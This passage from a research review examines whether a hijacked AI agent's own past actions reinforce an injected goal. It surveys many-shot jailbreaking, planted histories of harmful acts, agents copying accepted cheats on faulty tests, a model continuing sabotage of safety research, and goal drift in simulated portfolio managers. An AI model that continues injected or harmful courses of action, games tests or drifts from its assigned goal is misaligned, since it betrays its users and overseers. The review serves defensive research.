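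The experimenters changed only the model's apparent record, so self-conditioning has the same form as self-reinforcement, with mistakes in place of compliant steps. The effect also grew with the share of errors. The experiment doesn't establish why this happens, but the researchers suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will continue a record of poor work with more poor work. This fits the theory that a model infers from its transcript what kind of agent is acting.

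### Thinking and other remedies

Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation. They also suggest that the models may approach each turn independently because the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. They could ignore those answers because the user's messages still contained every word needed to work out the total.

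Asking models without a thinking mode to reason step by step did not have the same result. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when their histories contained artificial reasoning with errors. This test is harder to interpret, because a planted chain of reasoning can be wrong in several ways. Leaving the reasoning out of the history did not work, because the models then stopped reasoning.

The researchers also told models to check their previous total before each answer and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows and accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3 models in thinking mode barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one also helped little.

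A sliding window, which shows the model only its most recent turns, worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer with shorter windows. The window both removes old mistakes and shortens the context, so the test does not show which change helped. A running sum also needs only the latest total, but an office assistant with such a window could lose the user's request while keeping a record of the last document it forwarded.

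Thinking does not protect models against every planted mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and told them to check it before writing their own. The table shows the models' accuracy on the harder problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and HMMT 2025.

| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, one wrong draft | HMMT, no draft | HMMT, one wrong draft |
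|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

The open models lost far more accuracy than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Telling the open models that the draft was wrong generally did not restore their accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B still did badly when it had itself judged the draft wrong, although the Nemotron models largely recovered in such cases. In an arithmetic puzzle, the models' new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without one.

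The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task, so some models may have seen their own work. But the drafts appeared in the prompt, not in the model's earlier turns, so the experiment does not strictly test self-conditioning. It does suggest that the running sum may be an easy case for thinking models, because a wrong total lacks the argument that a wrong draft gives a model to follow. A hijacked agent's transcript may be more like a draft, since it can include the agent's reasons for what it did.

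Errors in a model's own chain of reasoning have mixed effects. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by changing one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, cutting off everything after it and having the model continue. About 45% of the continuations reached the right answer without acknowledging the error, 27% corrected it, and 28% carried it through to a wrong answer. With a simpler classification method, the last figure was 43%.

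### Repeated mistakes in agent benchmarks

Sinha and colleagues examined real agent tasks, which are messier than sums. They read annotated records of failed runs from three benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

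Those percentages show that repeated mistakes are common in failed runs. They don't show that the record of earlier mistakes caused the later ones, because the researchers did not edit these histories. An agent may keep repeating a bad search because it never understood the shop's search tool. The researchers also acknowledge that deciding which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective.

### A counter raised by 10

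*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) provides the clearest single case. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed a ledger one record at a time. Each record contained a code, two numbers and a random string. The model had to reply with the number of records so far, the code, the sum of the two numbers and the string. In 20 ordinary runs of 400 steps each, it never got the count wrong, and the result was the same on a second machine.

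In 20 new runs, Serval then edited one of the model's own replies at about step 100, raising its count by 10 and changing nothing else in the history. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. In a second version of the same runs, a reminder of the true count came before every later message, and all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

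The edited line clearly caused the later errors, but what this result means depends on how lines are scored. Measured against the true count, one wrong line raised the chance of a wrong next line from about 0% to 100%, so further wrong lines could not raise it more. Under the rule that Sinha and colleagues used for the running sum, every later line would be correct, because the model kept adding one to its previous count. Serval's experiment shows a single error persisting through the model's own record, while the running sum shows a record of errors making new errors more frequent.

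Another Serval experiment tested how well a reminder works when something keeps disturbing the count. A block of irrelevant text before each message made the model miscount in 15 of 20 runs. Adding the true count before every message prevented all counting errors. With neutral text of the same length instead, the model miscounted in 19 of 20 runs.

A single reminder, given just after the first error, was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which the model miscounted, five never returned to the true count and one returned only briefly. Four recovered but later went wrong again, and four recovered and stayed correct until the end of the test. The remaining run ended too soon to classify. Earlier wrong counts and the next block of irrelevant text both work against a single reminder, and 15 runs are too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

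Not every late error comes from an earlier one. The ledger task also required the model to flag codes it had already seen, and its error rate at this rose from 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with an error-free history, though this left only five late errors on each machine. Some late repeats were also harder to catch because the original code had appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier.

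The counter experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model, without a thinking step, on the very simple task of counting up by one. The reminders came from an outside program that always had the right answer, and few deployed agents have such a program. Serval also notes that carrying the count forward was part of the model's instructions, and makes no claim about goals.

### From mistakes to goals

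Experiments with planted mistakes show that models can give weight to their own earlier outputs even when those outputs are wrong. An injected goal could reinforce itself only if the model had this tendency, but the strength of the effect in sums and counters is weak evidence of its strength in a hijacked agent.

The main difference is that the hostile goal competes with the user's goal at every step. In the sum and the counter, the user's task requires the model to build on its last answer, so once a wrong count is in the history, following the instructions carries the mistake forward. The assistant that has forwarded a supplier document was asked to file an invoice, and forwarding a second document does not help with that. Serval's 20 out of 20 could therefore greatly overstate how long the assistant's own record would keep it forwarding documents.

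Other differences could make a hostile goal harder to remove. Serval's reminder stated the correct answer, but a reminder to file the invoice would not tell the assistant that the email was an attack, and the email would still be in the transcript. The assistant could also try to do both tasks, whereas a ledger line can hold only one count.

Self-conditioning also makes a model less accurate in general, but an attacker needs it to do specific tasks well. To leak the supplier documents, the assistant has to find the right folder and send each file to the right address. A model that only became less accurate would get worse at the attacker's task as well as the user's. The planted answers used by Nam and colleagues are closer to a goal in this respect, because the small models shifted towards one specific answer.

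Their test of opinions comes closer still, because the planted record opposed the model's usual behaviour. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to take sides on controversial issues, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor employees. Without a planted opinion, the models departed from their usual side less than 5% of the time. The models switched in 28% of responses when their own earlier turn supported the opposite side, compared with 18% when the user supported it. But the user had not told them which side to take, whereas the invoice assistant has an explicit request to follow. A closer test would give a model a clear instruction and a history of already having acted against it.

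## Experiments with planted behaviour: many examples and unsafe histories

Some experiments plant misconduct rather than mistakes in a model's history. The model's training or instructions forbid the behaviour, so it must either follow the rule or continue the behaviour. A hijacked agent faces a similar choice between following the user's request and continuing its own recent actions.

### Hundreds of examples

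Language models pick up patterns from examples in their context, which is called in-context learning. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) showed that this can override safety training. They gave models invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by a new harmful question. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently got it to answer the new question. On yes-or-no questions that test for a malevolent personality, about 128 examples were enough to make all five tested models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, give the harmful answers.

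The effect grew smoothly with the number of examples. Let P be the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after n examples. Averaged over many questions, the results fit a power law:

−log P = C × n⁻ᵅ + K

C sets the starting level, and a larger C makes the harmful answer less likely. The exponent α is the slope, which sets how quickly further examples raise the probability of that answer. A K above zero caps the probability, however many examples the model reads. The table uses invented values, with K = 0, to compare changing the starting level with changing the slope.

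| Examples | C = 10, α = 0.5 | C = 20, α = 0.5 | C = 10, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | under 0.001% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 0.3% |

Doubling C makes the model much safer after a few examples, but four times as many examples cancel the gain. With a lower slope, even 256 examples have little effect. A large effect can also go unnoticed. In the column for C = 10 and α = 0.5, going from one example to four makes the harmful answer about 150 times as likely, yet it still appears less than once in 100 tries.

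Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, where more worked examples improve a model's answers. This suggests models continue misconduct for much the same reason they continue any other pattern. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family picked up the harmful pattern faster.

The content of the examples mattered as well as their number. Examples of discriminatory answers did not make Claude 2.0 give deceptive ones, so a long history of misconduct was not enough by itself. But a mixture of examples from every harmful category except deception produced deceptive answers about as well as examples of deception did. The invoice assistant's history would be narrow, with one forwarded document after another, so this evidence suggests it would be more likely to lead to further forwarding than to disobedience in general.

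*Many-shot Jailbreaking* also tested whether the model needs to see the harmful answers as the assistant's own. In dialogues where the assistant insults the user, the only kind tested, swapping the user and assistant labels or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" shifted the starting level but left the slope almost unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B with four sets of dialogues in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Replacing the model's standard role markers with invented ones flattened the slope for the three sets of harmful questions, but not for the insults. A model's tendency to continue bad behaviour may therefore depend partly on whether the format presents that behaviour as its own.

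### Training and the slope

In tests by Anil and colleagues, ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start but did not reduce the slope. They then trained models on dialogues with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless reply. Neither supervised training nor reinforcement learning changed the slope much in tests with up to 30 examples.

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some containing 8 to 65 examples of bad behaviour followed by a proper reply. This flattened the slope, in several cases to about zero. With the longest dialogues that fitted in the context window, the trained model almost never gave a harmful answer, even on two sets of questions absent from its training. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before the training.

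The longer training dialogues may explain why this worked where the earlier attempt failed, but the studies also used different models. On one set of questions, the trained model still trended toward harmful answers as examples were added. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers would return on those questions at about 256 examples, which would take about four times as much text as the model can read at once.

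*Many-shot Jailbreaking* also reports a large effect from a plain warning. In a test with 205 examples, warning text before and after the dialogue cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. A short statement about how to treat past actions could therefore affect a model's behaviour more than hundreds of those actions do.

For models that read images as well as text, *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to jailbreak success rates. Its inputs include the number of harmful examples, their share of all the examples and the variety of harm they cover. The curve accurately predicted success rates for combinations the researchers left out when fitting it. The share matters for agents because a transcript usually mixes compliant steps with many ordinary ones.

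A hijacked agent may follow the injected goal for only a few steps before it has a chance to recover. The power law suggests that a few examples have a small absolute effect on a well-trained model, but it comes from tests of 2023 and 2024 models answering separate questions.

### Three harmful acts and a free choice

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested newer models with much shorter histories. Each of its 100 scenarios lists three harmful things the agent has already done and prompts the agent for its next action. The scenarios are split evenly across ten fields, including finance, healthcare and research integrity. In one, the agent has joined a chat to ask for leaked exam material, paid for it and used it to plan its studying. A classmate now asks whether the agent will keep using it.

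In every scenario, the model has two safe options and two harmful ones that continue or escalate the misconduct. In the exam scenario, the safe options are to tell the instructor and stop, or to seal the material away and ask the integrity office for a ruling. The harmful options are to quietly keep using the material or to share answers with allies. The model sees no scores that mark an option as safe or harmful.

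Rodríguez Salgado tested 17 models under two system prompts, the general instructions that come before a task. The neutral prompt contained only an instruction to choose an action. The other added one sentence requiring the model to stay consistent with the strategy in its history. The table shows how often ten of the models chose a harmful action.

| Model | Neutral prompt | With the consistency sentence |
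|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

Under the neutral prompt, six of the 17 models never chose a harmful action and two did so 4% of the time. The other nine did so between 13% and 76% of the time. The consistency sentence raised the rate for every model, and in the Claude and GPT-5 families it affected the larger models far more than the smaller ones. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that the ability to follow demonstrations, which makes large models better at long tasks, also makes them better at continuing a harmful course of action.

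Some models escalated the earlier misconduct instead of only continuing it. In one scenario, a graduate student has discarded inconvenient survey responses and disguised the filtering as planned, and an advisor asks for the raw data. Under the neutral prompt, 16 of the 17 models provided the data. With the consistency sentence, 13 chose a harmful action, and nine of those chose to backdate a document to make the exclusions look planned from the start.

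### Safe, mixed and reordered histories

Rodríguez Salgado combined the consistency sentence with three safe past actions to test whether the sentence caused harm by itself. No model then chose a harmful action more than 8% of the time. The sentence made models continue whatever behaviour the history showed, safe or harmful.

Models differed widely in how they responded when the safe acts were replaced with harmful ones one at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of harmful choices rose from 4% to 100% after a single harmful act. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one and 98% after two. GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 3% after one and rose to 76% after two. This increase with the number of past harmful acts resembles the strengthening that self-reinforcement would produce, but in all these runs the model was also instructed to be consistent.

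Rodríguez Salgado retested five models with the four options in a different order, and most of the models' rates barely changed. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate under the neutral prompt fell from 76% to 47%. Part of its original rate therefore came from a preference for an option's position in the list.

The study did not test safe past acts with a neutral prompt, so it does not show how much the harmful history contributed to Gemini's rate with the neutral prompt. The 4% rate with a safe history suggests that the history mattered, but the consistency sentence in that test was steering the model toward safe choices. The missing comparison matters less for the six models at 0%, because a harmful history can't have raised a rate that is still zero.

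Each model answered each scenario only once per prompt, and the results could be noisy. With three harmful acts and the consistency sentence, Claude Opus 4.7 chose a harmful action 91% of the time in the main test but only about 70% in the test of mixed histories. Rodríguez Salgado also switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. In the running-sum experiments by Sinha and colleagues, thinking stopped models from being influenced by their earlier errors, so reasoning might lower the high rates in *History Anchors* too, though the paper does not settle this.

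The models also picked an action from a list instead of carrying it out. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) offers some evidence on how much this matters. In its tests of Qwen2.5-32B, the model's one-token choice predicted its next tool call almost perfectly. But the model acted harmfully less often when it had to find the relevant facts with tools, as agents usually do.

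### Resuming an unfinished act

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark in which agents act using working tools in a sealed test environment. Its 20 scenarios cover jobs such as issuing refunds, preserving legal records and shutting down a model. Each scenario gives the agent four tools: two for inspecting the situation, one that commits a violation and one that resolves the matter safely. A log that the agent cannot alter records its actions, so harmful talk without a harmful act does not count as a violation.

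The researchers tested each model in three ways:

- The user gives it an ordinary, legitimate task.
- The user asks directly for the harmful act.
- The model receives a history in which an assistant got the same harmful request, inspected the situation and issued the harmful tool call, which has not yet returned a result. The user's new message is the single word "Continue".

In the last condition, Wu and colleagues counted harm only if the tested model made the harmful call itself. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model did so.

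| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Resumed history | Resumed minus direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

Two other services could not accept an unfinished tool call, so the researchers wrote the call out as text in the assistant's message. Harm rose from 60% to 100% for another version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 21% to 53% for a model labelled GPT-5.5 offered by a third-party service.

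Comparing resumed histories with ordinary tasks overstates the influence of the history, because only the resumed histories contain a harmful request. It is fairer to compare them with the same request made directly. For Qwen3.8-27B, the request alone accounts for nearly all the harm. The other three models often refused the direct request but carried it out when they found the work already in progress.

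Wu and colleagues then cut the history off after about a quarter, half or three quarters of the assistant's text. DeepSeek V4 Flash did harm in 85% of scenarios after the full history and in none after the shortened ones. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 40% of scenarios after the full history, and in 5%, 20% and 5% after the quarter, half and three-quarter histories. All six of its harmful runs with shortened histories were among the 22 in which the history ended with a complete tool call. In the other 38, the history stopped partway through reasoning or other text. A fully specified action therefore seems to influence a model more than a long but unfinished plan.

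In all 60 runs behind DeepSeek's zeros, the model either ran out of time or left the matter unresolved. It never used the safe tool, so the zeros are not evidence of recovery.

### Why the resumed histories do not isolate self-reinforcement

Unlike the direct request, the resumed history includes the assistant's reasoning, the results of its inspections and the unfinished call. It also moves the harmful request to an earlier turn, and the user's latest message is an instruction to continue. Wu and colleagues say their comparison measures the joint effect of these changes, and they propose adding and removing the observations, the plan and the pending action separately.

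The history also contains no completed harmful act. A call without a result suggests an interruption, so the obvious next step for a model told to continue is to issue the call again. For the invoice assistant, this would be like stopping it just before it sent the first document and then telling it to carry on. A test of self-reinforcement would have to start after the assistant had sent that document.

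The harmful request in RogueHandoff-20 also comes from the user, so an assistant that resumes the work is following its user's instruction, whereas a hijacked assistant is following text in an email.

A modified Qwen model with weakened refusals wrote all the histories, so every tested model except Qwen3.8-27B was continuing another model's work. A model's own history might influence it more, because the reasoning would resemble its own, or less, because a model that refuses readily would seldom produce such a history. The results for Qwen3.8-27B do little to settle this, because it did harm so often after the direct request that its rate had little room to rise.

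Wu and colleagues ran each condition once per scenario, so a single scenario changes a rate by 5 percentage points. In paired tests, the increases for DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 were larger than chance would easily produce, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.016 before correction for testing several models. The increase for GLM-5.3 Flash was borderline, and the one for Qwen3.8-27B could easily be due to chance. The low rates on ordinary tasks are also imprecise, since a model that did no harm in 20 scenarios could still have a true harm rate of up to about 14%.

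### Cheating after an accepted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested agents whose history included an explicit rule against the behaviour. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test required.

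Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid showed agents the same cheat, marked as accepted, and described it as either a teammate's work or the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents cheated when it was described as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it was described as their own. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, without being shown a cheat. A record of having cheated therefore probably made cheating more likely, although this compares separate experiments.

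Authorship does not appear to explain the increase. If agents were inferring their character from their acts, their own cheat should have influenced them at least as much as a teammate's, but it influenced them slightly less. Vaid's other experiments support two simpler explanations, that agents take the record as permission to cheat and that they learn a working method from it.

Changing only the status of the cheat gave evidence that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. When the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents who cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance as a reason to copy the cheat. But 34% still cheated in an experiment where an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, so permission doesn't fully explain the cheating. Agents can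 also learn from a cheat that the faulty test can be passed and how to pass it. Even an unattributed snippet of cheating code raised the rate among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

The first accepted cheat made most of the difference, as the table shows for three models.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
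| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

If a hijacked agent's own acts worked the same way, the goal would strengthen after the first act and barely strengthen after that. However, these cheats were by teammates, and Luna had almost no room to rise after the first cheat.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty team record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Many in the first group had probably cheated on the first problem too, so the result reflects the influence of their own cheating as well as their teammate's. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the carry-over depended on the conversation.

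Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a past cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The influence of past misconduct therefore varies greatly between models of similar age, even when the rule and the record are the same.

Vaid also found that agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A planted history written by a person may be less convincing to a model than a real one, so tests that use such histories, including those in *History Anchors*, may understate how much real acts influence the model.

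### Developers' tests of continuing misconduct

Developers have begun to test whether their models continue misconduct already in the transcript. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview continue runs that already contained small acts compromising safety research. The model continued compromising the research more often than earlier Claude models did. Its written reasoning also became a less faithful account of what it was doing, much more so than in the Opus and Sonnet models.

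This test resembles a hijacked agent's situation more closely than a test with a list of options does, because the model continues an agent's run and chooses its own actions. But a higher rate than earlier models had does not show how much the planted acts contributed. Measuring that requires comparing the model's rate with its own rate in matching runs without those acts.

A simpler test uses a prefill, which is text that someone else writes as the start of the model's answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview mentions cases in which the model continued harmful output after a prefill instead of refusing. Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but Anthropic reports that it was slightly more susceptible to prefills.

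The Mythos Preview card also describes late refusals in unedited runs. In five of them, the model worked on getting another model to give instructions for making methamphetamine, submitted a strong answer, and only then announced that it refused on ethical grounds. Having already done the work did not stop the model from objecting, but the objection came too late to prevent anything.

### Past acts and permission to continue

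In the newer experiments, a few past acts could have a very large effect when the context also gave the model a reason to treat them as acceptable. In *History Anchors*, the reason was an instruction to stay consistent. In RogueHandoff-20, it was the user's request and the word "Continue", and in Vaid's records, it was the system's acceptance. None of these experiments shows that leading models continue misconduct merely because they appear to have begun it.

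The neutral-prompt result in *History Anchors* is evidence that harmful acts often don't automatically make the next one much more likely. After three harmful acts in a row, six models made no harmful choices in 100 scenarios. At a true rate of 3%, 100 independent choices would include at least one harmful one about 95% of the time, so any increase from the history was probably no more than a few percentage points.

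The result does not rule out a smaller effect, because a few examples can multiply a very low probability many times without visibly changing behaviour, as the power law illustrates. The result also doesn't extend to every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often chose harm without any instruction to be consistent, and the models in the many-shot experiments needed no explicit permission after enough examples.

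Real hijacks could last much longer than experiments with planted histories suggest. A planted history can contain actions the model would never have chosen, alongside an obviously safe alternative. A hijacked agent has already found the attacker's instruction convincing enough to follow, and it may keep complying for that reason alone, like the easily diverted runs in the invented invoice logs.

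The hostile email may also give the invoice assistant the permission that was missing from the neutral prompt. The email stays in the transcript and presents forwarding as a legitimate request, so the assistant could treat the record of forwarding one document as a reason to forward the next. If so, the assistant's own acts would reinforce the goal only while the email, or the assistant's belief in it, remained in the context.

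## Long simulations: drift from an assigned goal or persona

In a long simulation, the agent produces its own history over many steps, whereas in experiments with planted histories someone else chooses its past acts. Researchers measure goal drift, a growing departure from the agent's assigned goal, and persona drift, a growing departure from its assigned or trained character.

An agent can drift because its original instruction loses influence as more text follows it. It can also drift because its own earlier actions lead it away from that instruction, and only this second cause is self-reinforcement. In the first case, the invoice assistant becomes easier to divert with every email it opens, even if it has never forwarded a document.

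The two explanations predict different results. If agents drift because they forget the instruction, harmless filler should cause as much drift as the same amount of real work, and repeating the instruction should end the drift. If they drift because they follow their own earlier actions, filler should have little effect, repeating the instruction may not be enough, and replacing those actions with neutral ones should reduce the drift.

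### A simulated fund manager

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as portfolio managers at a fictional firm called Apex Capital. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter, during which the agent read prices and news and traded stocks with tools. Some stocks served this goal and others served the rival goal of maximising profit, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was pursuing.

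In the 30-quarter pressure test, news articles and stakeholder emails argued for the rival goal but never told the agent to adopt it. If the agent drifted, later articles praised the change. In the goal-switching test, the agent was instructed in its system prompt to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then to minimise emissions. The agent spent up to 64 quarters pursuing profit, and the researchers scored the next ten quarters. Some of these runs also included pressure to keep pursuing profit.

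The main drift score is the share of available money that the agent put into the right stocks in an ordinary run, which had no pressure and no earlier phase, minus the share in the test run. If the agent puts 80% of the money into the right stocks in the ordinary run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.2. If the test run does better, the score is zero, so random variation alone can produce a small positive average.

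All four models drifted under pressure when the system prompt only stated the goal. Their final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The drift nearly disappeared with a stronger prompt that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other one.

The stronger prompt did not prevent drift after a goal switch. Drift increased with the time the agent had spent pursuing profit, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least. Its drift score for purchases was zero in all 240 goal-switching runs, including those where it had already spent more than 90,000 tokens seeking profit.

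Arike and colleagues suggest that switching goals is harder because the agent has to act against its own record. Under pressure alone, an agent can keep to its assigned goal by repeating what it did in earlier quarters. A record of following the assigned goal may therefore help preserve it, just as a record of complying with an injected goal would help preserve that one. A long run without drift is also weak evidence that the agent is still following its instructions, since it may only be copying its earlier actions.

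A separate score measured drift by inaction. After the switch, the agent was supposed to sell the high-emission stocks it had bought earlier, so the researchers compared its final holdings with those from an ordinary run. Drift by inaction was consistently larger than drift by action. Without pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku made almost no wrong purchases, but it kept more of the old stocks after longer profit phases.

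The invoice assistant could do the same by filing the invoice but leaving in place a mail-forwarding rule it had created for the attacker. A test that counted only new actions would miss this.

### Which part of the history caused the drift

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the agent's history. They first tested the effect of distance from the instruction by replacing the whole profit phase with one long user message that repeated a single token, then applying the usual pressure. Drift was much lower than after a real profit phase, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score. Distance alone therefore explains little of the drift, although a repeated token may be easier to ignore than the same amount of real work.

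To test whether agents copy patterns in their history, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results with random sentences. An agent that copied this pattern would answer with nonsense and fail to invest, which counts as drift. Drift increased with the amount of random text. The researchers conclude that pattern-matching is the main cause of goal drift, consistent with the effect of many examples in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, but they call the evidence from this test only suggestive.

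That caution is justified. For each of the three models that drifted, the researchers compared drift after noise with drift after a real profit phase, across five phase lengths. The six correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.89. With only five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only one did. Both kinds of drift also tend to increase with phase length, so they could be correlated even if they had different causes.

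The noise also contained no goal. An agent that starts writing nonsense has copied the form of its earlier replies, but it isn't pursuing profit. The test therefore shows that a record can disrupt an agent's work, but not whether a record of pursuing one goal makes the agent favour that goal.

An additional test in the paper's appendix helps separate the transcript's effect from the portfolio's. When the profit phase ended, the researchers cleared the transcript but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. The agent still had to work out which phase it was in and sell the old stocks. Without the transcript, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase. The portfolio, which is stored outside the context, could not explain the increase by itself, so something in the transcript must have contributed to it.

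Together with the filler test, this result favours the explanation that the agent drifts because of what is in its transcript, rather than because it forgets its goal. It doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's own actions, because emptying the transcript also removed the market updates and tool results. The two tests are also not exactly comparable, because only the filler test included pressure.

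The agent's written reasoning may matter as well as its actions. Arike and colleagues had GPT-4o mini continue profit phases written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and vice versa. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's history than after its own. Sonnet made some wrong purchases after GPT-4o mini's history, which it had never done after its own. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, and a large gap between the models remained. If the effect is real, it may be because Sonnet's history contained more reminders of the final goal. The invoice assistant might likewise recover more easily if it had written that it still needed to file the invoice.

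Some agents drifted from their assigned goal even though they remembered it. At the end of one run with pressure, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what goal it was following. It correctly described both phases, including the instruction to minimise emissions, but said it was now choosing stocks only for growth and returns. In another run, the same question helped GPT-4o notice, after stating its goal, that it still held high-emission stocks, and it planned to sell them.

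### Newer models and an inherited transcript

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models, with profit as the assigned goal. Its score depends on the agent's current investments rather than its whole history. When the agent has invested all its money, the score is the share of that money in the wrong stocks, so it returns to zero if the agent fully recovers.

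GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The newer models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without thinking.

The researchers then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue the run for ten quarters under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking continued the drift and generally made it worse. With thinking on, Gemini and Sonnet usually recognised the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the correct goal.

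For Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this is good evidence that a history of drift can cause more drift, because the same models kept to their assigned goal under the same pressure when they had written the history themselves. But in the inherited runs, the transcript also came from another model, and the new agent took over a portfolio of the wrong stocks. These runs all continued the same transcript, so the results may depend on its details. A fairer comparison would use a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had kept to the assigned goal.

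Models also inherited drift in the goal-switching test. This time the agent had to minimise emissions first and then maximise profit. GPT-4o mini completed the first phase and the next ten quarters, and then a newer model took over. When the first phase lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten quarters. Most other models spent new money correctly but did not sell the old holdings.

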